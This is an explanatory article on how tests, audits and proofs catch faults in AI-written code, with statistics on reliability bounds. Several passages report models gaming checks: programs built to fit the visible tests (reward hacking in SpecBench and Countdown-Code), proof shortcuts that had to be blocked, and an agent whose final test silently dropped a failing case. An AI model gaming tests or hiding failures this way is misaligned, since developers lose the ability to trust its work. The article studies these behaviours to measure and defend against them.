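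An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in the paper's appendix, followed agents trying to speed up existing code for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of the isolated code but not its effect on training a whole model. Between the 10th and 100th steps, the gap between the success rates on these two measures rose from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence about correctness, because a component can become faster without speeding up the system around it.

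Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL database, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, which they attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed. More visible tests seem to help when the agent can make the features work together but has no sign that it needs to. They don't help if the combination is too hard for the agent.

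The gap between visible and held-out pass rates is an awkward measure for this experiment. Suppose an agent passes 100% of the visible tests and 65% of the held-out ones. If harder visible tests lower its visible pass rate to 74%, the gap falls from 35 points to 9 without any improvement in the program. The held-out pass rate alone better shows whether the extra tests helped.

### Failing held-out tests is not proof of cheating

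Zhao and colleagues defend the name "reward hacking gap" by arguing that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that follows the specification should pass both the visible and the held-out tests. A gap therefore shows that a program is wrong, but not why. When they sorted the generated systems by kind of failure, isolated features and missed edge cases were far more common than exploits, and weaker models produced more systems with isolated features.

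*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from other failures on hidden tests, which *SpecBench* does not. The researchers gave models programming problems with up to three visible tests each and kept the remaining tests hidden. They argue that ordinary mistakes and incomplete generalisation can also produce programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so this result alone is not evidence of reward hacking. They therefore had GPT-5-nano read the programs, and counted only those it identified as built to fit the particular visible tests. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.60 to 0.81. In EvilGenie, only half of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one were cheating.

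Khalifa and colleagues also calculate the cheating rate only among programs that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every visible test would have a cheating rate of zero and would look honest when it had only been unsuccessful.

Repeated sampling can produce a large gap without any cheating. In its simplest version, the model never sees the tests or their results, so it can't target them. The tests can still accept wrong programs 83% of the time, because sampling continues until a program passes. The right remedy also depends on the cause of the gap. Keeping the tests away from the agent prevents it from storing their answers, but it wouldn't have given the SQL database a shared record of its columns.

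### Training a model on test results

Test results can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs for many tasks and receives a reward for those that pass the tests, which makes it more likely to write similar programs in future. If a wrong program passes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, studied how much the quality of the tests matters here. They built a collection called HardTests for about 26,600 programming-contest problems. A language model writes small programs that generate test inputs, including some meant to break solutions that are too slow or that ignore a special case. Correct solutions by people supply the expected outputs. The researchers compared HardTests with TACO, an older collection, using contest sites' verdicts or official tests to decide which programs were really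 correct. The error shares among accepted programs were:

| Programs written by | TACO, easiest problems | TACO, hardest problems | HardTests, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.6% | 82% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7.3% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 37% | 18% |

The error share is far higher on hard problems than on easy ones, and on hard problems it is higher for weaker models, as in the work of Stroebl and colleagues. If a training run had used TACO's tests on the 7B model's programs for the hardest problems, about four out of five rewards would have gone to wrong programs. Many of those programs are too slow rather than logically wrong. Of all the incorrect programs that the three models wrote, 30% failed because they exceeded the time limit.

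He and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems that both collections cover. They ran the training once with each set of tests and the same settings, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The trained models then attempted 105 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Single attempt correct | At least one of ten attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
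| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the weaker tests slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, while training with the stronger tests raised it by about one percentage point. Training with the stronger tests also raised ten-attempt accuracy by 8.6 points, or nine of the 105 problems.

The single-attempt changes are small enough to be noise. In a second experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own programs for 4,989 problems, using HardTests to help choose one program per problem. Single-attempt accuracy fell to 36.0% when all the chosen programs had passed, to 34.0% when all had failed, and to 32.8% when the choice was random. There is no obvious reason why a random mixture should do more harm than failed programs alone, so the difference between those two results gives some idea of how much noise to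 expect. The order was more plausible on the ten-attempt measure, with 60.0% for passed programs, 57.1% for the random choice and 54.9% for failed programs.

TACO's tests also rejected 21% of the 7B model's correct programs, on average across difficulty levels, while HardTests rejected 8%. Training with TACO therefore probably withheld rewards from more correct programs as well as rewarding more wrong ones, and the comparison can't show which of these errors made the results worse.

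He and colleagues also did not measure whether the trained model's remaining mistakes had become harder for the training tests to catch. This seems possible, because the training rewards the mistakes that the tests accept. If so, a developer who used the same tests to check the trained model's code would see a higher miss rate than the one measured before training.

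## Methods that find failures the given tests miss

A wrong program passes its tests when no input triggers the fault or when the oracle accepts the wrong output. Methods that find more failures therefore bring in new inputs, a better oracle, or both:

| Method | Inputs | Oracle | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Random draws from a generator | A rule that every output must obey | Finding good rules, checking false alarms | Faults that the rule allows or the generator never reaches |
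| Fuzzing | Huge numbers of generated inputs | Usually crashes and hangs | Computing time | Wrong outputs without a crash |
| Differential testing | Any legal inputs | Another program's output | A second, independent program | Faults that both programs share |
| Adversarial test generation | Inputs aimed at likely mistakes | Usually a trusted solution | Expert time or model calls | Mistakes that the test writer doesn't think of |
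| Formal verification | Every input the specification allows | A formal specification | Writing the specification and the proof | Errors in the specification, and code outside the proof |

Developers can hold back the tests that these methods produce, or add them to the visible tests, which had mixed results in SpecBench.

### Checking a rule on many inputs

A property-based test has a generator, which draws legal inputs, and an oracle, which checks that each output obeys some general rule, or property. The test therefore doesn't need an expected value for each input. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, draws 100 inputs by default. If one fails, the library looks for a smaller input that also fails, so the developer has less to read.

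The choice of property decides whether such a test can expose the faulty leap-year line, `return year % 4 == 0`:

| Property | Result for the faulty line |
|---|---|
| Every leap year is divisible by 4 | Holds |
| A year and the year 400 years later get the same answer | Holds |
| Any 400 consecutive years include exactly 97 leap years | Fails, because the line gives 100 |

Even a million tests of the second property would all pass, because the faulty line depends only on the year's remainder after division by 4, and adding 400 doesn't change that remainder. The property is plausible because the Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years.

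The third property exposes the fault from any starting year, so one test is enough. A tester who knows that the average Gregorian year has 365.2425 days could write it without thinking of 1900, because 0.2425 × 400 is 97. The check is still only partial, because a function that applied the correct rule to the following year would also give 97 leap years in every 400.

A property-based test's ability to find faults depends as much on its input generator as on its property. For example, a test might check that a century year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 400. If the generator draws years uniformly from 1900 to 2299, 100 draws miss the fault 47% of the time, as with any other random test. If it draws only century years, each draw has a 75% chance of exposing the fault, and ten draws miss it about once in a million runs.

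*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* gives an example of a generator that leaves out the failing inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property-based tests and ordinary tests for 16 of the faulty HumanEval solutions. One solution had to return one value if a number is prime and another if it isn't, but it treated zero and negative numbers as prime. The property-based tests all missed this because they only drew numbers from 1 upwards, while the ordinary tests, which included 0, −1 and −7, caught it.

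Property-based tests and ordinary tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13. Property-based tests did better on a Fibonacci function that is too slow for large inputs, because they used inputs up to 100 while the ordinary tests stopped at 35. The researchers had first removed 7 of 146 property-based tests and 48 of 468 ordinary ones because the tests themselves were wrong.

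Models have often written weak properties. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes earlier work in which many properties only checked that an output had the right type, and others were false.

### Properties from the documentation

Newer models can write useful properties for large programs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 one documented feature at a time from ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. In the main comparison, the model calls cost about $2.20 per feature. The program's documentation stated the property for 78% of the tests.

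One test checked cronie, a job scheduler. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in cronie's manual and compared the model's output with the times cronie listed for randomly generated schedules. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday, which excludes Monday. But for a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

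Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs to the programs' maintainers, who had confirmed 109 and rejected three by the time of the study. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The rejection rate was low because an agent and then the researchers checked the failures before reporting them. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered failures, nine were real bugs and the other 21 came from mistaken expectations in the tests, so a developer who runs such tests has to allow time for false alarms.

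An agent can also remove a useful test while trying to avoid false alarms. In one session, the agent reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange, but the final version of the agent's test no longer generated such calls. Someone who kept only the final tests would have missed the failure, so Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's reports as well.

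Some documented rules are hard to test because the program's output doesn't show whether it followed them. For example, cronie doesn't report whether it read a line as a setting or as a job. The agent used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to find out. It wrote 1,000 settings and then the line under test, so an error meant cronie had read that line as a setting.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer can run for hours without a specification, since its usual oracle only checks for crashes and hangs. Fuzzing suits programs that read complicated input, such as compilers. But of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, and the other 156 were wrong results.

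Fuzzers can still find failures that property-based tests miss. Naziri and colleagues ran the agent's tests and two specialised fuzzers, MetaMut and GrayC, on GCC and Clang for 12 hours each. MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC found four, and the agent's tests found four that neither fuzzer found. MetaMut also covered the most branches, although the comparison favours the fuzzers because the agent's tests targeted only 30 features of each compiler.

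Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs and a model supplying properties from the documentation. They didn't test the combination.

### Comparing two programs

Differential testing can detect wrong results without a stated rule, because a second program supplies the expected outputs. Comparing `is_leap` with Python's `calendar.isleap` on every year from 1900 to 2299 exposes all three errors. A comparison with Excel would miss the error for 1900, because Excel also treats 1900 as a leap year. The method only finds inputs where the programs differ, and somebody still has to decide which program is wrong.

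The second program can be another part of the same software. In PostgreSQL, `nth_value` returns one value from a chosen range of rows, and `array_agg` lists all the values in that range. The agent in Naziri and colleagues' study generated small tables and ranges and checked whether the two functions agreed. They disagreed when the query asked for the first value in a range that started one row later and excluded tied rows. `array_agg` listed a value, but `nth_value` returned nothing. These options are all documented, but the failure needs an unusual combination of them.

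This test discards any query that PostgreSQL rejects, so it can't detect when PostgreSQL rejects a valid query. PatchDiff, which compares an agent's fix with the developers' fix, is also a form of differential testing.

### Inputs that people chose to break programs

Adversarial test generation starts from the mistakes a programmer is likely to make. The programming-contest site Codeforces has a large record of people writing such tests. Once a program passes the site's initial tests during a contest, other users can try to "hack" it by submitting an input meant to break it. They gain points if the hack succeeds and lose points if it fails.

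*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks, which are inputs that made a submitted solution fail, for 5,578 Codeforces problems. They show which edge cases experienced programmers thought of and the site's tests missed. Some may be easy to find, because the number of tests run before hacking varies between problems. Codeforces shortens very long inputs in its records, so the collection has few of them and leaves out 104,765 successful hacks.

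Even skilled people often propose inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Of about a million attempted hacks, 15.4% used illegal inputs. Hort and Moonen report a success rate of 42.1%, but their counts (393,382 of 1,002,339) give 39.2%. Neither figure estimates what share of programs were wrong, because users chose programs they thought they could break.

### Why easy mistakes inflate a test generator's score

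A test generator can look very good if most of the wrong programs in its evaluation are easy to catch. To avoid this, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark TC-Bench in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*. They started with hundreds of thousands of wrong contest submissions and recorded each one as a row with a 1 for every official test it failed and a 0 for every test it passed. After initial filtering, they removed the programs that failed more than 80% of the tests.

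For each problem, they then chose as many programs as the rank of the table, which is the largest number of rows that don't depend on each other. For example, the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. They looked for programs that failed different tests. The final benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems.

The best test generator was Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that takes the expected outputs from a correct solution. Its tests excluded 62.96% of these programs. Without a correct solution, the best result was about 36%. On a subset of 100 problems, one method excluded nearly all of the unfiltered wrong programs but only a little over half of the selected ones. All the generators used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

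Luo and colleagues also argue that a number of tests equal to the rank is enough to distinguish all the patterns of error. This is true for the programs and tests in the table, but other faults might require more tests. A faulty program that passes every official test has a row of zeros, just like a correct program. The faulty leap-year line has such a row for the tests of 2023, 2024 and 2000. TC-Bench therefore measures how well generated tests find faults that official tests already catch.

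### Auditing tests that had accepted the programs

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for faults that official tests miss. They used 20,375 accepted C++ programs that people had submitted to AtCoder for 106 problems of medium difficulty. For each problem, they took the first 200 accepted programs, or all of them if there were fewer.

The five agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two different agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent saw only the problem and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit, so it couldn't tailor an input to a particular program. It wrote at most 50 inputs per problem that might expose any slightly wrong solution. The median time per problem was 12.9 minutes for Codex and 5.8 minutes for Claude Code.

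Codex usually combined several strategies, such as very large inputs and traps based on the problem's wording. For 103 of the 106 problems, it also wrote its own wrong solutions and searched for inputs on which their outputs differed from the accepted solution's.

Some of the inputs that exposed faults were tiny. In one problem, a program had to find the length of the longest piece of text that appears twice without overlapping itself. For the text "aa", the answer is 1, but one accepted program gave 0 because it handled the first letter in separate code that didn't update the longest length.

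### From a disagreement to a confirmed fault

Xie and colleagues ran eight accepted human solutions to each problem and treated the majority answer as correct. They flagged a program if it gave a different answer or crashed. The agent had seen one of the eight solutions, so that solution had only one vote.

Accepted solutions can be wrong too, so the researchers checked the flagged programs further. The counts for Codex were:

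| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's inputs expose a fault and the official tests don't | | 746 |
| Exclude programs that the official tests catch as too slow | 10 | 736 |
| Exclude failures that don't repeat reliably | 7 | 729 |
| Exclude programs that a larger vote supports | 125 | 604 |
| Exclude harmless rounding differences | 15 | 589 |

The larger vote used accepted submissions to the same problem. It cleared 125 programs, 123 of which were for a single problem. On that problem, the majority of the original eight disagreed with most of the 200 accepted submissions.

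When a vote could not settle a dispute, the researchers used brute-force solutions, which try every possibility. These are too slow for large inputs, but they are simple and less likely to share a clever solution's mistake. In a later check, brute force showed that a newly written solution and the programs it was meant to check were all wrong because they had misread the problem in the same way.

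The researchers also had to show that the inputs were legal. For each problem, a language model wrote a validator, a small program that checks whether an input meets the conditions in the problem statement, without seeing the inputs that had exposed faults. Each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. In a further test, validators for some of the problems rejected all 416 deliberately illegal inputs.

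Across the five agents, the researchers dropped 1,094 programs because every input known to break them was illegal. In one AtCoder problem, for instance, a program must put tasks in order, and the specification guarantees that their dependencies contain no loops. An input with a loop has no right answer, so a program that crashes on it hasn't violated the specification. Some of the 1,094 programs may still be wrong, because the researchers didn't look for legal inputs to replace the illegal ones. Each of Codex's 589 findings had a legal input that exposed the fault.

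The 589 programs are 2.9% of the 20,375. Each agent exposed between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they exposed 906, or 4.4%. One of the researchers checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none.

The total of 906 is a minimum. The other four agents together exposed 776 wrong programs, and Codex exposed 459 (59%) of them. If Codex also exposed 59% of all the wrong programs that the official tests accepted, there are about 1,000 such programs. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one agent to expose tend to be hard for the others.

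These shares don't apply to AtCoder as a whole, because the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to the chosen problems. They also don't apply directly to model-written code, since people wrote all the programs.

### Why the official tests remained the better single judge

The agents' tests found faults that the official tests had missed, but they also missed faults that the official tests had caught. Xie and colleagues compared them on 26,682 wrong programs that AtCoder had rejected, without counting failures due to slowness:

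| Tests | Wrong programs detected |
|---|---|
| Official | 93.6% |
| The five agents, separately | 91.9% to 93.2% |
| Random, up to 50 inputs | 82.7% |

The official tests caught 1,136 programs that Codex's tests missed. Most of the programs that the official tests appear to miss actually time out on them. Counting those timeouts as detections would raise the official tests' detection rate to 99.4%.

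This comparison favours the official tests, because it includes only programs those tests had once rejected. The audit of accepted programs favours the agents for the opposite reason. Together, the results support using an agent's tests alongside the official ones, but not in place of them.

### Applying the method to model-written programs

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used 41 Codeforces problems published after the test-writing model's training data ended. Several models wrote 1,964 solutions, of which 596 compiled and passed the public sample tests. At least 63 of those 596 (10.6%) were wrong. The problems had an average of only one public sample input file each, so this error rate is weak evidence about thorough test suites.

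Claude Code's tests caught 95.2% of the 63 wrong programs. The best existing generator caught 80.9%, and a simple random generator caught 45.3%. These figures may overestimate detection in general, because the 63 include only programs whose faults at least one of the methods found.

This experiment also showed that model-written programs make a weaker oracle than human-written ones. The researchers had a group of model-written solutions vote on the correct output for 1,795 inputs. On 15 inputs, the winning answer differed from that of the human solutions. Brute force showed that the winning answer was wrong on 13 of these, and the researchers concluded by reasoning about the problem that it was also wrong on the other two.

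### What a proof adds

All of these testing methods leave some inputs untried unless the range is small. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification has preconditions, which state which inputs are allowed, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the output. In Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, the leap-year function could start like this:

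```
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  requires year > 1582
  ensures leap == (year % 4 == 0 &&
                   (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition, and the part after `ensures` is the postcondition. Dafny would reject this program because the faulty line doesn't satisfy the postcondition for a year like 1900. This works even if the developer never thinks of that year, as long as the specification contains the century rule.

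In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models can write a program and prove it correct. The models received formal specifications and usually had five attempts, seeing the verifier's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean generally needs more of the proof written out. The tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages aren't a direct comparison.

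Most of the tasks involved only one function. The best success rate on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Bursuc and colleagues had to block shortcuts such as Lean's `sorry` command, which stands in for a missing proof.

### When the specification is incomplete or wrong

A proof is only as useful as its specification. Here is what a verifier would accept with three different postconditions for the leap-year function:

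| Postcondition | Faulty line | Full rule | Always False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap exactly when the full rule applies | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| If leap, then divisible by 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Leap exactly when divisible by 4 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

The second postcondition is true but incomplete, so even a function that always returns False satisfies it. The third is wrong, and a verifier that uses it would accept the bug and reject the correct program. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes this problem as the gap between intent and specification. Checking the specification's syntax and types doesn't catch either fault, since all three postconditions are well formed.

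Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps in their own benchmark. When they inspected a sample of specifications, they found a handful that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions when a model translated them from another language, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

The risk is greater when the model writes both the program and its specification. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B added assertions to correct programs. It scored 0.89 for assertions that could run, 0.63 for assertions that held on correct runs, and only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions. The paper cites an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which no fault could violate.

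*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined a system in which models write verified Dafny code. In 10.6% of the results on LiveCodeBench problems and 5.3% on HumanEval, the postconditions weren't tied to the separately defined specification. These postconditions could still be meaningful, so the percentages don't measure how many were too weak.

Tests can help check a specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions that were too weak, and Dafny still accepted the programs. Adding test assertions exposed the problem, because Dafny has to prove each expected answer from the postcondition. With the incomplete leap-year postcondition, for instance, it can't prove that 2024 is a leap year.

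The wrong postcondition is harder to catch. Dafny could prove the expected answers for 2023, 2024 and 2000 from it, so the developer would still need a test for a year like 1900. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites the Verus-SpecGym benchmark, where running the specifications caught errors that model judges had missed.

### Failures outside the proof

Even a correct theorem may cover only part of a program's job. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI system that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It therefore doesn't show that the library makes files smaller or can read files from other programs.

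Fuzzing a verified Lean version of zlib turned up failures that its proofs didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. The overflow was in the C++ code that Lean programs need to run. According to the post's conclusion, a second bug could make the program unavailable and came from a missing specification. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports a total of two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code.

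The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, false proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in all its stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the bug in the next version. Several independent programs can also check Lean proofs, so a developer can run the same proof through more than one. This is differential testing again, and it catches a false proof only if at least one checker doesn't share the bug.

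## How much reliability a passing result supports

A run of passing tests can rule out high failure rates, but it can't show that a program has no faults. The rates it can rule out depend on the number of tests and how the tester chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random and independently, and the program gets all of them right. A program with a failure rate of 0.1% would do that 74% of the time, one with a rate of 1% about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% only 0.2% of the time. The result would therefore be very unlikely if the failure rate were well above 1%.

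Testers usually report this as a 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate q at which n tests would all pass just 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 tests, it gives a bound of 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound to about 1.5%.

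The 95% is not the probability that this program has a failure rate below 1%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs fail on 1% of inputs and the other 100 never fail. If each program gets 300 random tests, about 44 of the 900 pass, along with all 100 of the others, so nearly a third of the passing programs have a 1% failure rate. That share, like the error share among accepted programs, depends on how many programs were bad at the start.

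If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. But a developer normally repairs the fault, and the repaired program then needs to be tested on 300 new inputs. Passing the old ones is weaker evidence because the developer or the model has already adapted the program to them. Generating many programs and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence. If a model writes 1,000 programs, each wrong on a different, random 2% of inputs, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes all 300 tests. A developer who keeps that program and quotes a 1% bound is understating its failure rate by half.

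The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If `return year % 4 == 0` passes 300 random tests on years from 1901 to 2099, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1% for those years, but can't claim anything about 1900.

Developers choose the inputs for most test suites by hand, so the tests aren't random samples. The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote passes a suite of more than 900 tests, and misapplying the rule of three to that result would put its failure rate below 0.33%. The compiler failed 16.7% of SpecBench's held-out tests, but those aren't a random sample of everyday C programs either, so neither number is its failure rate in use.

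### From a failure rate to failures in use

A program with a low failure rate can still fail often if people use it heavily. A program that is wrong on one input in 100,000 passes 1,000 random tests 99% of the time. At a million calls a day, it fails about ten times a day.

The tester in this example did nothing wrong, but 1,000 tests were far too few for a program with that much use. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 failures a day:

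| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To support a claim of at most one expected failure in N calls, a tester needs about 3N passing random tests. For a claim of one failure in a million calls, that means about three million tests. This is practical for a function that runs in a microsecond, but impractical for a test that starts a database and takes ten seconds, because three million runs would take almost a year on one machine.

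Using the program can provide some of the missing evidence, but only if somebody would notice a failure. Suppose users report one in every thousand wrong answers they receive. A million calls without a report then provide about as much evidence as 1,000 tests with a perfect oracle, and the bound is again 0.3%. Crashes are easier to notice than wrong results, so a long run without complaints is better evidence against crashes than against wrong results.

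The average of ten failures a day also assumes that inputs arrive independently. A calendar program that called the faulty leap-year function only with the current year would be right on every call until the end of 2099 and wrong on every call in 2100. The long-run average would describe neither period well. Faults that depend on a date, a customer's settings or the size of a database tend to behave like this, and they can cause thousands of failures at once after years without any.

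### Auditing a sample of accepted programs

The rule of three concerns one program and many inputs. A team that accepts hundreds of generated programs a week also needs to know what share of them are wrong. It can pick a random sample of the accepted programs and run a stronger check on them, such as expert-written tests or a comparison with a trusted program. Because the team runs this check only on the sample, it can use one that would be too slow or expensive to run on every program.

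Suppose 12 of 400 sampled programs fail the stronger check, which is 3%. If that check never rejects a correct program but finds only a share d of the wrong ones, the corrected error share is

0.03 / d.

If d is 90%, about 3.3% of accepted programs are wrong, and if d is 50%, 6% are. Among 10,000 accepted programs, that means between 333 and 600 wrong ones. The audit has found 12 of them and the rest are still in use, so the audit is mainly useful for estimating how many programs are wrong.

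The sample size adds further uncertainty. A count of 12 in 400 is compatible with a rate from about 1.6% to 5.2%, at 95% confidence. Combined with the uncertainty about d, this gives a range from just under 2% to about 10%. Doubling the sample would reduce the sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty about d.

A team can estimate d by running the stronger check on programs it already knows are wrong. Planted faults are convenient, but GPT-4-turbo's results as a judge suggested that they can be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. Faults that users reported after release are more realistic. If the stronger check catches 14 of 20 programs with such faults, the estimate of d is 70%. This is probably still too high, because unreported faults are likely to be harder to find.

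Each of the 12 failures is also worth reading carefully, since this takes little time and can change the estimate. If four of them are correct programs that broke an arbitrary rule in the tests, the observed share falls from 3% to 2%, and the corrected range becomes 2.2% to 4%.

These estimates are valid only if the sample is random. Developers tend to look at changes that seem risky, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how many there are. A team can still sample important code more heavily if it estimates the failure rate for each group separately. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 programs handle payments. A random sample of 400 would include about 40 of them, and even if all 40 passed, the bound on the failure rate for payment programs would be around 7%. The team could instead randomly sample 300 payment programs and 300 others. If 2% of the payment sample and 4% of the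 other sample fail, the estimated failure rate for the whole collection is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 4%, or 3.8%. Pooling the 600 results would give 3%, because payment programs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection.

An audit with no failures needs the same correction for missed faults. If all 400 programs pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the share of wrong programs, but if the check finds only half of the wrong programs, the bound doubles to 1.5%. The result goes out of date when the team changes the generating model or gives it harder tasks.

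### Estimating what both auditors missed

Two separate audits of the same code can indicate how many faults neither has found. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. If half of the new catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose auditor A finds 60 faults, auditor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found half of A's faults. If B also finds half of all faults, then B's 50 imply a total of 100. In general,

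estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common,

which here is 60 × 50 / 30. The two auditors found 80 different faults between them (60 + 50 − 30), so the estimate leaves 20 that neither has seen.

This reasoning requires that a fault A has found is no more likely than any other to be one that B finds. That is rarely true of software, because an obvious fault attracts both auditors. The following faults would produce exactly the same counts:

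| | Total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Hard faults | 175 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 120 |
| All faults | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

This example has 120 unseen faults, not 20. The two auditors' finds are independent within the hard group, so applying the formula to that group alone gives the correct total, 35 × 25 / 5 = 175. The error comes from mixing the groups, which introduces the same positive covariance as in the joint-miss formula. Auditors can reduce this error by sorting their finds by kind before comparing them, but only if the kinds differ in difficulty.

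With similar auditors, such as two agents running the same model, the estimate is best read as a minimum, as was the figure of about 1,000 wrong programs in the AtCoder audit. If the auditors specialise in different faults, the estimate is too high. A fuzzer that finds 60 crashes and a tester who finds 50 wrong results may have only ten faults in common, and the formula would then give a total of 300, however thorough they both were.

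Matching the reports also takes care, because two auditors can describe the same fault in different words or reach it through different inputs. If they recognise only 25 of their 30 shared faults, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120. False alarms raise the estimate too, since they add to one auditor's count but seldom to the overlap. The method is very unstable when the numbers are small. If one auditor finds six faults and the other finds five, the estimated total is ten with three in common, but 15 with two in common.

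### Checks that stop without failing

All these calculations assume that the checks ran. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project in which some checks had not run. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, had used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

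She could not review the code herself, so she relied on other controls. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it without access to the first agent's conversation. Changes then went to a private copy of the platform where she could try them out, and nothing reached the live system without her approval. For hard decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers.

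This worked well for anything she could see on a screen and failed most clearly for things she couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so checks that didn't run were left out of the total.

Missing results can greatly inflate a reliability claim. If a team plans 300 checks but only 240 return a result, and all 240 pass, the report gives a pass rate of 100%. Applying the rule of three to those 240 results gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate, which is fair if the missing checks are a random selection. But if the 60 missing inputs are the ones that made the program hang, the real failure rate is around 20%. The team can avoid this mistake by counting each missing result as a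 failure until somebody explains it, or by comparing the number of results with the number of planned checks.

Silent failures like the amateur project's also occur elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a scan of 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system that answers research questions. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

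For some known failures, the operator also had the fault put back and confirmed that the matching test then failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. With the leap-year function, a developer would delete the century rule from a correct version and confirm that the suite fails. The method also exposes tests that never run, since they can't fail, but it only covers faults that somebody already knows about.

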